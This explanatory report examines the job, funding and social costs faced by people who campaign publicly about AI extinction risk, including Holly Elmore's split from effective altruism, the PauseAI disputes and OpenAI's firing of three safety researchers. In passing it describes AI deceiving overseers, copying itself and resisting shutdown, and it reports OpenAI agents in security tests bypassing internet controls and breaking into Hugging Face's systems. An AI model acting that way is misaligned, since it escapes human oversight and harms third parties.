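# Social and professional costs of campaigning publicly about AI extinction risk

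## Who campaigns about AI extinction risk and what counts as a cost

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. People who warn of it mostly worry about two scenarios. In the first, someone uses powerful AI to design a biological weapon or bring down critical infrastructure. In the second, the AI itself escapes human control by deceiving its overseers, copying itself and resisting shutdown, possibly after AI has begun to improve AI faster than anyone can follow. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a news report from September 2026, describes both scenarios.

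Researchers disagree about the odds by several orders of magnitude. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Because the question also covers disempowerment, these figures are not estimates of extinction alone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses them as a benchmark for its own poll. Some researchers reject such estimates. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and regretted it, calls talk of extinction "baseless speculation" that hides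 more urgent problems. Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replies that it is worth knowing whether most of the field sees a concern.

A campaigner is anyone who publicly tries to persuade others that AI extinction risk is serious, or that governments or companies should restrain AI development. Some campaigners report losing jobs, grants, friends or reputation because of their campaigning, and some report threats or legal pressure. Even a sincere report may not show whether the campaigning caused the loss or how often such losses happen.

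### The people who campaign

Some campaigners work for the companies they warn about. Evan Hubinger leads the AI company Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Others quit so that they can speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google in 2023 for that reason, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

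For many academics, campaigning has meant signing a public statement. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and US congressman Ted Lieu. Signing takes little time, and the signatories range from assistant professors to billionaires.

Some people campaign about AI extinction risk for a living, or try to, as nonprofit staff. PauseAI, a protest and lobbying group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, had by its own account spent under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by two PauseAI organisers, da Rui and Fournes, uses four activist roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. Scientists and communicators are "citizens", who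 make concern normal. "Reformers" brief politicians and draft policy, "rebels" force the issue through defiance, and "change agents" organise everyone else. Da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI among the change agents, but admit that most readers would take it for a rebel group because it holds protests. This mismatch matters for the costs of campaigning because employers and funders will react to the role they think a campaigner plays.

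The protests have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In London, more than 300 people marched that February, and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reports that roughly 1,000 marched on 21 November.

Politicians are the most recent group to join the campaign. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a US ban on superintelligence. Politicians risk losing votes and their colleagues' goodwill. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

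People also move between these groups. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, resigned, and then started a nonprofit to warn about AI, so anyone counting "employees who suffered" has to decide whether he was an employee at the time.

### From the first letters to September 2026

Campaigning on a large scale began in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months and has 31,810 signatures. PauseAI (2023) announced a protest outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels for 23 May. On 30 May, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside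 pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2024 two senior figures, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI amid disputes over safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

In July 2026, during internal security tests, AI agents at OpenAI bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Later that month, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a call for ways to slow development. Public attention jumped in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz was calling the risk "scary as hell", and within days Coxon's post had passed 100 million views. Leike's earlier post, which Lichtenberg describes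 as nearly identical, had drawn 6.1 million.

### Four kinds of loss

The first kind of loss that campaigners report is refused or lost work, such as a dismissal, a contract that an employer does not renew or an unsuccessful job application. For people who live on grants, the equivalent is a rejected proposal, a reduced budget or a grant that is not renewed. A shortage of money does not by itself show that a group lost funding because of its campaigning. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI's reserves would run out in October 2026, but a group can run out of money because funders dislike its campaigning, because they doubt its plan, or because it has asked too few of them.

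Social distancing here means that friends, relatives or colleagues withdraw from the campaigner. Public hostility covers ridicule, insults, threats, attacks by politicians and legal demands from opponents. The title of Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* is a mild example of public hostility.

Some of these losses are easier to verify than others. A dismissal has a date and usually a letter, but a job offer that never came or a friend who stopped calling leaves almost nothing for an outsider to check.

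Costs can be imposed, meaning that someone else inflicts a loss because of the campaigning, or chosen, meaning that the campaigner accepts the loss as part of campaigning. Joep Meindertsma, for example, chose to put his job as head of a software firm on hold to start PauseAI. The distinction matters because the size of a chosen cost is good evidence of how strongly someone holds a view, but very weak evidence of how others treat people who hold it.

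Real cases often mix chosen and imposed costs. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Kokotajlo, on leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He chose to refuse, but the potential loss was imposed on him. Hinton's departure is harder to classify, because a person who resigns before speaking may do so because they expect trouble if they stay. An outsider would then record a chosen cost, when staying might have led to an imposed one.

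### What the penalty is for

Campaigners may be penalized for their beliefs, the policy they demand, the way they campaign, or the people or groups they are associated with. They tend to describe a penalty as punishment for their beliefs, while employers and funders have good reason to attribute it to one of the other three.

The 2023 documents distinguish fairly clearly between believing in the risk and supporting a particular policy. The Center for AI Safety's sentence affirms the risk without demanding any specific action, and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it. The pause letter calls on companies like his to stop work. An AI company could therefore punish an employee for joining a call to halt training without punishing the belief its own chief executive had endorsed. Anthropic in September 2026 is a similar case. Hubinger stated the belief about as bluntly as possible while leading a research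 team there, and two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported the account he was backing. This doesn't show that a junior employee would be equally safe, or that any of the three could have called for Anthropic to shut down.

The manner of a campaign includes its tone as well as its legality. Police have arrested members of Stop AI, a group in Oakland, California, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The arrests are a cost of campaigning in the sense that the members were only there to campaign. But police would presumably also have arrested people who blocked the doors in a dispute over wages, so the arrests were presumably a response to the manner of the protest rather than its subject.

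Campaigners can also be judged by the movement people associate them with. Much of the early money and talent for AI safety research came from effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing good by evidence and calculation, and according to an article in Transformer, the public can hardly tell the two apart. The same article quotes a former Biden official as saying that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists are "the devil". If a campaigner is received coldly there, the reason may be EA's reputation rather than anything the campaigner said about extinction. Violence by others can also harm campaigners' reputations. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, but its volunteers still had to explain the connection.

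A speaker's association with an employer can also count against them. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) notes that critics have often dismissed technology leaders' warnings about existential risk as marketing or as a bid for favourable regulation. Alexander argues that the charge is false, partly because researchers with no company ties are just as worried. Whether or not it is true, an Anthropic researcher and a university professor can face hostility for different reasons when they make the same claim.

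### Attribution

Attribution is the claim that campaigning caused a particular loss. Suppose an engineer speaks at a rally in March and her employer lets her go in June. The reason may have been the speech, a cancelled project, an old quarrel with her manager, or an internal document she quoted from the stage. The test is whether she would have kept the job if she had stayed at home, which nobody can observe directly.

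An email in which the manager complains about the rally is strong evidence that the employer acted on the employee's public speech. It is also useful to know what happened to colleagues on the same cancelled project who never spoke in public. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often speak out when they are already unhappy at work, and unhappy employees lose or leave jobs at a higher rate anyway. The employer's stated reason is of limited use, since an employer who did act on the speech would have a motive to give a different reason.

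### Why stories do not add up to a rate

Suppose now that investigators settled attribution in every known case. They would still not know how common the losses are. Prevalence is the share of a defined group of campaigners who suffer a given cost over a given period, and a pile of true stories is compatible with almost any prevalence. Take an invented population of 2,000 campaigners:

| Share who suffer a cost | People who suffer it | Share of those who go public | Public stories |
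|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| 40% | 800 | 1 in 40 | 20 |

A newspaper reader sees 20 stories in both worlds, although the risk from campaigning is modest in the first and close to 50% in the second. The number of stories is the population times the share who suffer a cost times the share of those people who go public, so a reader who knows only the population and the number of stories cannot work out either share. The stories do set a minimum for the share who suffered a cost, but no maximum. If all 20 are true, at least 1% of the 2,000 suffered one. If five turn out to have another explanation, the minimum falls to 0.75%.

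This problem is called selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases people hear about differ systematically from those they do not. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers. The paper gives several reasons for the gap, including changes to the wording and more than two years of AI progress, but the first is that the audience was self-selected. A survey about lost jobs would be biased in the same way if it circulated among people already angry about the issue.

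Publicity also affects which cases become well known. Coxon's post got about sixteen times as many views as Leike's, and Lichtenberg points to research on how chance differences in timing, or in who shares a post first, can decide which message spreads. The best-known case of a campaigner's loss may therefore not be typical.

Estimating how common a cost is requires a denominator, the number of people who could have suffered it. The choice of denominator can affect the result more than anything else. Twenty cases would be 2% of the roughly 1,000 people who marched in London in November 2026, about 0.06% of the 31,810 signatures on the pause letter, and about 0.015% of the 134,015 on the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The two large lists are poor denominators for most purposes because many people on them only typed a name into a web form and risked nothing.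 A better denominator would be a group with roughly equal exposure, such as everyone who worked at a given company and criticised it by name in a given year. The year matters because, according to Lichtenberg, the extinction claim was long outside "career-safe" political speech, and a rate from 2023 may not hold after September 2026.

A comparison group is also needed to estimate how many job losses campaigning caused. If 5% of the 2,000 campaigners lose their jobs in a year, that is 100 people. If 4% of similar people who never campaigned also lose theirs, about 80 of the 100 would probably have lost their jobs anyway, and campaigning accounts for about 20. If the comparison rate is 1%, campaigning accounts for about 80, though nobody could identify which 80 people those were. These estimates require the two groups to be similar in field, seniority and restlessness, which is hard to arrange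 because people choose whether to campaign.

### The people who say nothing

Striking stories can make losses look more common than they are, but victims' silence can make them look rarer. Someone who signed the kind of promise that Kokotajlo refused cannot easily describe what happened next. A job seeker has a strong reason not to tell the next employer about a quarrel with the last one, and a nonprofit that hopes to apply again may keep a rejection to itself. In the invented example, this kind of silence reduces the share of victims who go public from one in five to one in forty.

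Others keep silent because they expect a cost, whether or not it would come, which is called a chilling effect. The Center for AI Safety wrote when introducing its 2023 statement that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and da Rui and Fournes say they often hear from volunteers in law and risk management that senior people hold back because of their reputations. Both are second-hand impressions from organisations with a cause to advance, and neither includes a count. Two protesters at the November march in London gave only their first names in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, and one of them apologised twice for sounding like science fiction. They may have feared an employer's reaction or just been shy with a reporter.

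Fear can also be out of proportion to the danger, since one famous dismissal may silence hundreds of people whose own employers would not have cared. Yet a strong chilling effect can also hide a real danger. If the people with the most to lose keep quiet, a disproportionate number of campaigners will be emeritus professors and founders with savings. An accurate count of campaigners' losses would then be low, even if a junior researcher who said the same things would lose their job.

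## What campaigners say about friends, colleagues and community

Most of the available information on the social costs of campaigning comes from campaigners and the people who reply to them online. Holly Elmore, founder and executive director of PauseAI US, has described at length the costs she has faced.

### Holly Elmore's break with effective altruism

Elmore belonged to EA for about a decade. She organised for the movement at Harvard from 2014 to 2020 and then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA. In 2023 she led the first PauseAI protest in the United States, according to Shapira in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, a podcast interview from October 2026.

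Around the end of 2025, she wrote to her old movement on the EA Forum, its main discussion site. She wrote that pursuing PauseAI had forced her to quit her job and eventually to give up "all the comforts of a community I loved". She said the community had been something like an extended family to her, and that it had made her choose between it and doing the right thing.

Elmore resigned, so leaving the job appears to have been her choice. In her message, "forced" could mean either that her employer gave her an ultimatum or only that she could not do both kinds of work at once.

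The loss of the community is easier to trace because she wrote about it as it happened. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), a running thread of short forum posts, she urged effective altruists in December 2022 to pull together after the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor. She still called herself an effective altruist in February 2024, but by June 2025 she was writing of "my former community" and comparing herself to a spurned lover. These posts are better evidence than a later memory, and they suggest that the break was real and came after she began campaigning for a pause.

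The thread also records an early quarrel over a protest at OpenAI in February 2024. Elmore wrote in a press release that the company had changed its charter, when it had changed only its usage policy. She corrected the mistake and told the other protesters. That night Mikhail Samin, who had attended, sent her a draft post that called the messaging deceptive, and she spent part of an evening meant for celebration sobbing in a bathroom. Samin replied that the charter error was an honest mistake, but he objected that even the corrected materials let people believe OpenAI was building military AI, when its work with the Pentagon's research agency was on open-source cybersecurity tools. He added that he had not wanted to hurt her.

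### How effective altruists answered

Few of the people who replied to Elmore's message at the end of 2025 doubted that she was hurt, but they disagreed with her about the cause.

Several commenters blamed Elmore's tone. One said that her generalisations about effective altruists made her look closed to persuasion, and Elmore agreed that she was closed to it. Another, Tristan, warned that she was pushing away people who might have sympathised. Elmore took this as a threat to stop caring about the risk. Someone who had worked on a project with her staff pointed out that Tristan had made big personal sacrifices to work on AI risk and supported her strategy.

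One commenter who replied had muted Elmore on social media more than a year earlier because her posts had become more combative and less careful, but still called her a person of courage and integrity. This suggests the commenter withdrew because of how she campaigned. But the commenter also thought AI would very likely not end the world, so a difference of belief may have played some part. Others liked her tone. One argued that it attracts people who are tired of EA's professional culture but still think like effective altruists.

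In another reply, a commenter attributed the whole dispute to strategy, arguing that people were bound to disagree because it is so uncertain how well a pause movement would work, how much useful safety research anyone can do inside an AI company, and how likely catastrophe is. Elmore answered that most objections to a pause stem from the worry that effective altruists who supported one would lose their standing with the industry and their access to it. If she is right, the coldness she met was a penalty for the policy she demanded, but it was not a penalty if, as the commenter's view implies, many people just declined to join a movement they expected to fail. Strategy alone is still a poor explanation for a lost friendship, since people stay friends despite much larger disagreements.

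Another commenter noted that PauseAI US had done very well in the forum's 2024 donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a fund, although it narrowly missed a share of the money. The commenter also noted that Elmore's posts on AI had earned a good deal of net approval on average over about two years. One exception was a post that told readers they were deluded and selling out, which stood at +3 after 60 votes. The EA Forum's *PauseAI* topic page lists a score of 129 for a post about an international protest that Elmore wrote with two colleagues, and 141 for "Why I'm doing PauseAI" by Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK. Elmore was arguing for the same cause to much the same readers in both of her posts, so the gap between their scores suggests that tone matters a lot to how the forum receives a campaigner, though the posts differed in other ways too.

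The friendly votes did not persuade Elmore, who said they came from younger and less involved readers, while the hostility came from the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she had lived and worked. Both can be true, because a forum score adds up the opinions of strangers, and she was describing a much smaller group whose opinion she cared about. She had made a similar distinction in June 2025, when she wrote that effective altruists in other countries might not support the AI companies but were not the influential ones, and that the people letting her down were in the Bay Area and Washington. A user named Denkenberger replied that, in that case, her complaint was with the minority who want to speed AI up, not with EA as a whole.

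### Ridicule, hunger and empty meetings

Elmore's story combines a belief, a policy, an abrasive style and a very close-knit movement. Accounts from other settings separate some of these.

Early in 2026, the academic David Krueger recalled that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of several people who had called him crazy for worrying about existential risk. Krueger said Zaremba made the remark at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning in New York. By 2026, Zaremba was saying publicly that such risks "have to be taken seriously". Krueger did not mention losing a job or a friend, and his brief, one-sided account, given ten years later, doesn't show whether the remark was contemptuous or teasing. It came seven years before the pause letter, so it was almost certainly a response to Krueger's belief itself rather than to the letter's demand or PauseAI's protests.

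Replying to Elmore in June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had struggled with courage, especially while he worked at OpenAI. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing might well kill everyone, and he thought that peer pressure and status affect even people who believe themselves immune. In the same thread, the researcher Esben Kran said that the policy professionals he met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause. Kokotajlo's account is stronger evidence than Kran's because he was describing his own experience.

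Morgan (2026), who interviewed Guido Reichstadter for UnHerd, reports that he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025 and took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He was 45, a father of two, and had gone on hunger strike over climate change three years before. A few days after he began, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The press covered both men, but neither company responded. In Morgan's account, Reichstadter talks about the danger and about finding people willing to resist, and does not complain of losing friends. He chose to go hungry and presumably accepted the risk of being ignored. He was also awaiting trial over earlier protests at OpenAI. In August 2026, *'Regain Your Humanity'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that another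 protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, had been jailed for locking OpenAI's doors.

Volunteers tend to report milder problems. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast on which Elmore appeared and volunteers for PauseAI US, recalls that in 2023 "everybody was laughing at us". Another volunteer, commenting under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician and called the resulting meeting with a staffer "woeful", mainly for lack of preparation. A PauseAI protester in Britain did not seem to feel like an outcast. Answering a claim that activists have an aura of evil, the protester wrote that most people who met the group thought it naive, raised technical objections, or suspected it of working for Elon Musk.

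Some people gained from campaigning. Fournes, a former AI engineer who now runs PauseAI, wrote that it took more than 30 years to give up cynicism and see that individuals can change history. Miller saw protest turnout grow from a few dozen people to an estimated 300 within eight months, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Elmore lost her community in EA but helped to build another in PauseAI, where she said she had found the spirit that once drew her to EA, among people who were not there for status or an easy life.

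Campaigners do not always lose friends or colleagues over disagreements, either. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, wants to tell the general public about the harm unchecked AI development could cause. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) writes that she keeps meeting colleagues and friends who disagree. Some worry more than she does about over-regulation, and some see the public as a wild god that nobody should wake. She responds to their views point by point and does not mention anyone cutting her off.

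### Does frankness protect the speaker?

Nate Soares thinks campaigners bring some of the cold reception on themselves. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. While promoting the book that summer, he argued that people are very good at reading social cues, so a campaigner who talks about extinction as though it were shameful teaches listeners to see it that way. He said campaigners are more likely to get a serious hearing if they present it as an obvious and serious threat.

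Soares also argued that campaigners who fear extinction often talk about a milder danger because they expect it to be better received, and that listeners can sense the mismatch. He described a dinner at which the other guests suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps within three years, was a bigger worry. Soares used "courage" to mean stating the real worry plainly. He added that this is compatible with politeness, and that nobody should pretend to be more certain than they are.

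His best evidence was the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, including some who praised the book in private. Even politicians who accepted the message seemed to expect that repeating it in public would hurt them.

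One commenter objected that the dinner story shows that some beliefs about AI go over well, but is no evidence about how a speaker should present them. The case of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is similarly inconclusive. Soares thinks the bill failed because its modest reporting requirements made no sense as a response to extinction risk, while a friend who helped write it thinks it was slightly too controversial. Soares conceded that the veto is consistent with both explanations. Another commenter had met fierce resistance to the words "extinction" and even "AGI" in a report written mostly in 2023, and thought that Soares was right about 2025 but would have been wrong two years earlier.

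Shapira's experience in 2026 supports that last view. A few weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Shapira and another volunteer spoke to senior congressional staff, who ruled out a treaty and joked about "face huggers" when the Hugging Face break-in came up. A couple of weeks later, after Coxon's post, staff were asking how much money the government should give its AI safety institute. The news had changed, but nothing in Shapira's account suggests that the volunteers had become bolder. Soares, who had been blunt all along, saw the same shift. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes a magazine report in which Soares says he used to fight for lawmakers' attention, and then had about six of them drop in on a single meeting with urgent questions.

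Elmore's case is a harder test for Soares's argument and at first seems to count against it, since she is clearly not embarrassed. Soares could reply that she goes well beyond naming the danger and condemns the people she is talking to. A more important limit on his argument seems to be that his good results came mostly from people who had never met him, or knew him only through a friend of a friend, and who lost nothing by agreeing with him. Elmore was speaking to a community in which many people worked for AI companies, hoped to, or had friends who did. Frankness may well persuade a general or a senator and still end a friendship with someone whose salary depends on the work being criticized.

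### Campaigners who do the leaving

Campaigners sometimes distance themselves from others too. In another EA Forum post, Elmore announced that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving. She also said she would not go to parties where she had to be nice to them, and would mute or block many others.

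A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing, told her that writing off people like this was not a good idea. Another cited a survey of forum users in which 39% wanted either an immediate pause on AI or a permanent ban on building AGI (AI as capable as a human), and only 5% wanted to go faster. A defender replied that she meant only people who put the chance of catastrophe in double digits and still socialise with AI company staff or take the companies' money.

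A count of the friends Elmore has lost would therefore combine losses she chose with losses others imposed on her. One person muted her, and she pulled away from her friends at the labs. Who acted first probably varied between friendships, and each side tends to describe its own step as a response to the other's.

People who work on AI safety inside the companies also report social costs. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, with a long and anguished explanation, Elmore publicly called him a "sellout". She repeated the charge to Shapira in 2026, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, where she also criticised several allies and her host. Some commenters on Soares's essay about courage compared lab employees to Nazi officials. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that he would consider it a bonus if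 people who make such comparisons ostracised him, and later reworded the remark to make it less sarcastic.

### The split between PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US shared a name and much of a reputation but had separate leaders. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes began their appeal for support with a note that it did not concern PauseAI US. Later that year PauseAI, which was short of money, told its supporters by email that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership".

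According to the email, PauseAI would go on criticising harmful actions but would not attack anyone's character, because such attacks conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence and drove off people the movement needed. Elmore argued in a post on X, which a commenter quoted in the discussion, that working for the AI companies or defending them is wrong, and that there is no right way to tell people so because their wrongdoing is why they object to the criticism. According to a critic's summary, she also argues that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, that an angry confrontation may be what starts to change someone's mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits.

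Yudkowsky sided with PauseAI and said that in its place he would be frantic to cut the tie. Elmore had publicly attacked him, so he was hardly neutral. Richard Ngo, another well-known AI safety writer, found the stated principle absurd, because people need to judge one another's character in order to cooperate. Some suspected that PauseAI had cited the principle to avoid stating a more personal reason, and one blamed pressure from funders.

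People who had kept their distance from the movement gave more concrete reasons. One person in Britain had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they believed the whole organisation endorsed Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of what the American group did. David Kasten, who works on AI safety, reported that Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he had meant as a joke, though another commenter had read the post as she did. Elmore had also called for Nuremberg-style trials of AI company employees, and one objection was that safety researchers who might otherwise give campaigners evidence have little reason to help someone who wants to prosecute them.

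Elmore says she herself once expelled the founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal things, and complains that they then chose a name very close to PauseAI's. One of those founders, Reichstadter, parted ways with Stop AI in August 2025, shortly before his hunger strike. Morgan writes that he left amid internal disputes, while Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group says it removed him. These quarrels were over tactics, tone and whose conduct would damage whose reputation. Hostility to belief in AI extinction risk cannot explain them, because everyone involved wants AI development to stop or pause.

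### What a personal account can establish

Elmore is the best person to say that leaving EA felt like losing a family, which no payroll record or survey would have captured. First-person accounts can also suggest how such losses might come about. Kokotajlo's description of status inside an AI company, or the British recruit who held back because of a leader in another country, gives a researcher something specific to look for.

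Campaigners' accounts are much weaker evidence of other people's motives. Elmore believes effective altruists let the industry charm and intimidate them. Fournes believes Yoshua Bengio keeps some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. Either may be right, but both are guessing, and such guesses can easily be wrong. For example, an observer could have taken Elmore's absence from the EA Forum's 2025 donation election for a boycott, but she explained that her father was dying and she had no time.

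Secondhand accounts can get even simple facts wrong. In the discussion of that same message, one commenter criticised PauseAI because protesters had interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer. The commenter withdrew the criticism after checking with a friend and learning that the protesters were from Stop AI.

The accounts also don't show how common any of this is. Most of them come from leaders, podcasters and habitual forum writers, who have more enemies and more readers than an ordinary volunteer. It is unknown whether Elmore's experience or Fournes's is more typical.

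## Dismissals, resignations and refusals to hire

It is often hard to establish why someone lost a job, even when reporters can ask the employer. Employers tend to give a short reason without details, and outsiders cannot check the longer account given by the person who lost the job. The most prominent dispute so far, at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, led to an open letter, several company statements and questions from members of Congress, but the two sides still disagree about why it happened.

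### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had posted their worries publicly, and thezvi collected the posts after the firings. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans. Wang had warned about speeding towards AI that improves itself, and had signed July's call for a slowdown. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

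Most of their advocacy, though, took place inside the company and was about keeping AI models' reasoning readable. Recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it to catch a model that is planning something harmful. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper on why companies should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026 they feared that new designs would let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

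*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot see. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

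Korbak's outside contacts came through the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, to investigate it, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would get too little access, while the vice president for research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property.

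On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to automatically delete their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak recalled that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

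The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* compares the reasons that, by their own accounts, OpenAI gave them instead:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
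| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also wrote that OpenAI's handling of the firings was making former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers go on talking openly with the rest of the field.

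Their posts on X went further than the letter. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and wrote that he thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and the Associated Press (2026) reported. Korbak believed the company had fired him for warning over several months that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances.

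OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It said the decisions were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It also said it agreed with the letter about outside assessors and about keeping models monitorable. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not publicly said what the violations were.

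A company spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's inbox in itself. Wang, however, says the inbox was the only reason she heard. If both are telling the truth, OpenAI must have objected to something Wang did with the access, or to something it never mentioned to her.

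### Why the motive remains open

OpenAI's silence about the details doesn't show whether the firings were justified. Understanding AI notes that a guilty employer would have an incentive to keep quiet, and thezvi, who sympathises with the researchers, accepts that a company with good reasons might have legal and ethical grounds for keeping them private. The researchers' denials don't settle the question either, because people who had leaked would also deny it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. METR declined to comment on the firings but has since hired Greenblatt, so it presumably doesn't share OpenAI's suspicion.

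The case for retaliation rests mostly on who the three were and when they lost their jobs. They had been pressing OpenAI on its most sensitive technical decision. METR's report on the break-in, which Korbak had helped to make possible, had come out in late August and badly embarrassed the company. The reasons they report are also vague and differ from one another, as one might expect if OpenAI had decided to fire them and then looked for grounds.

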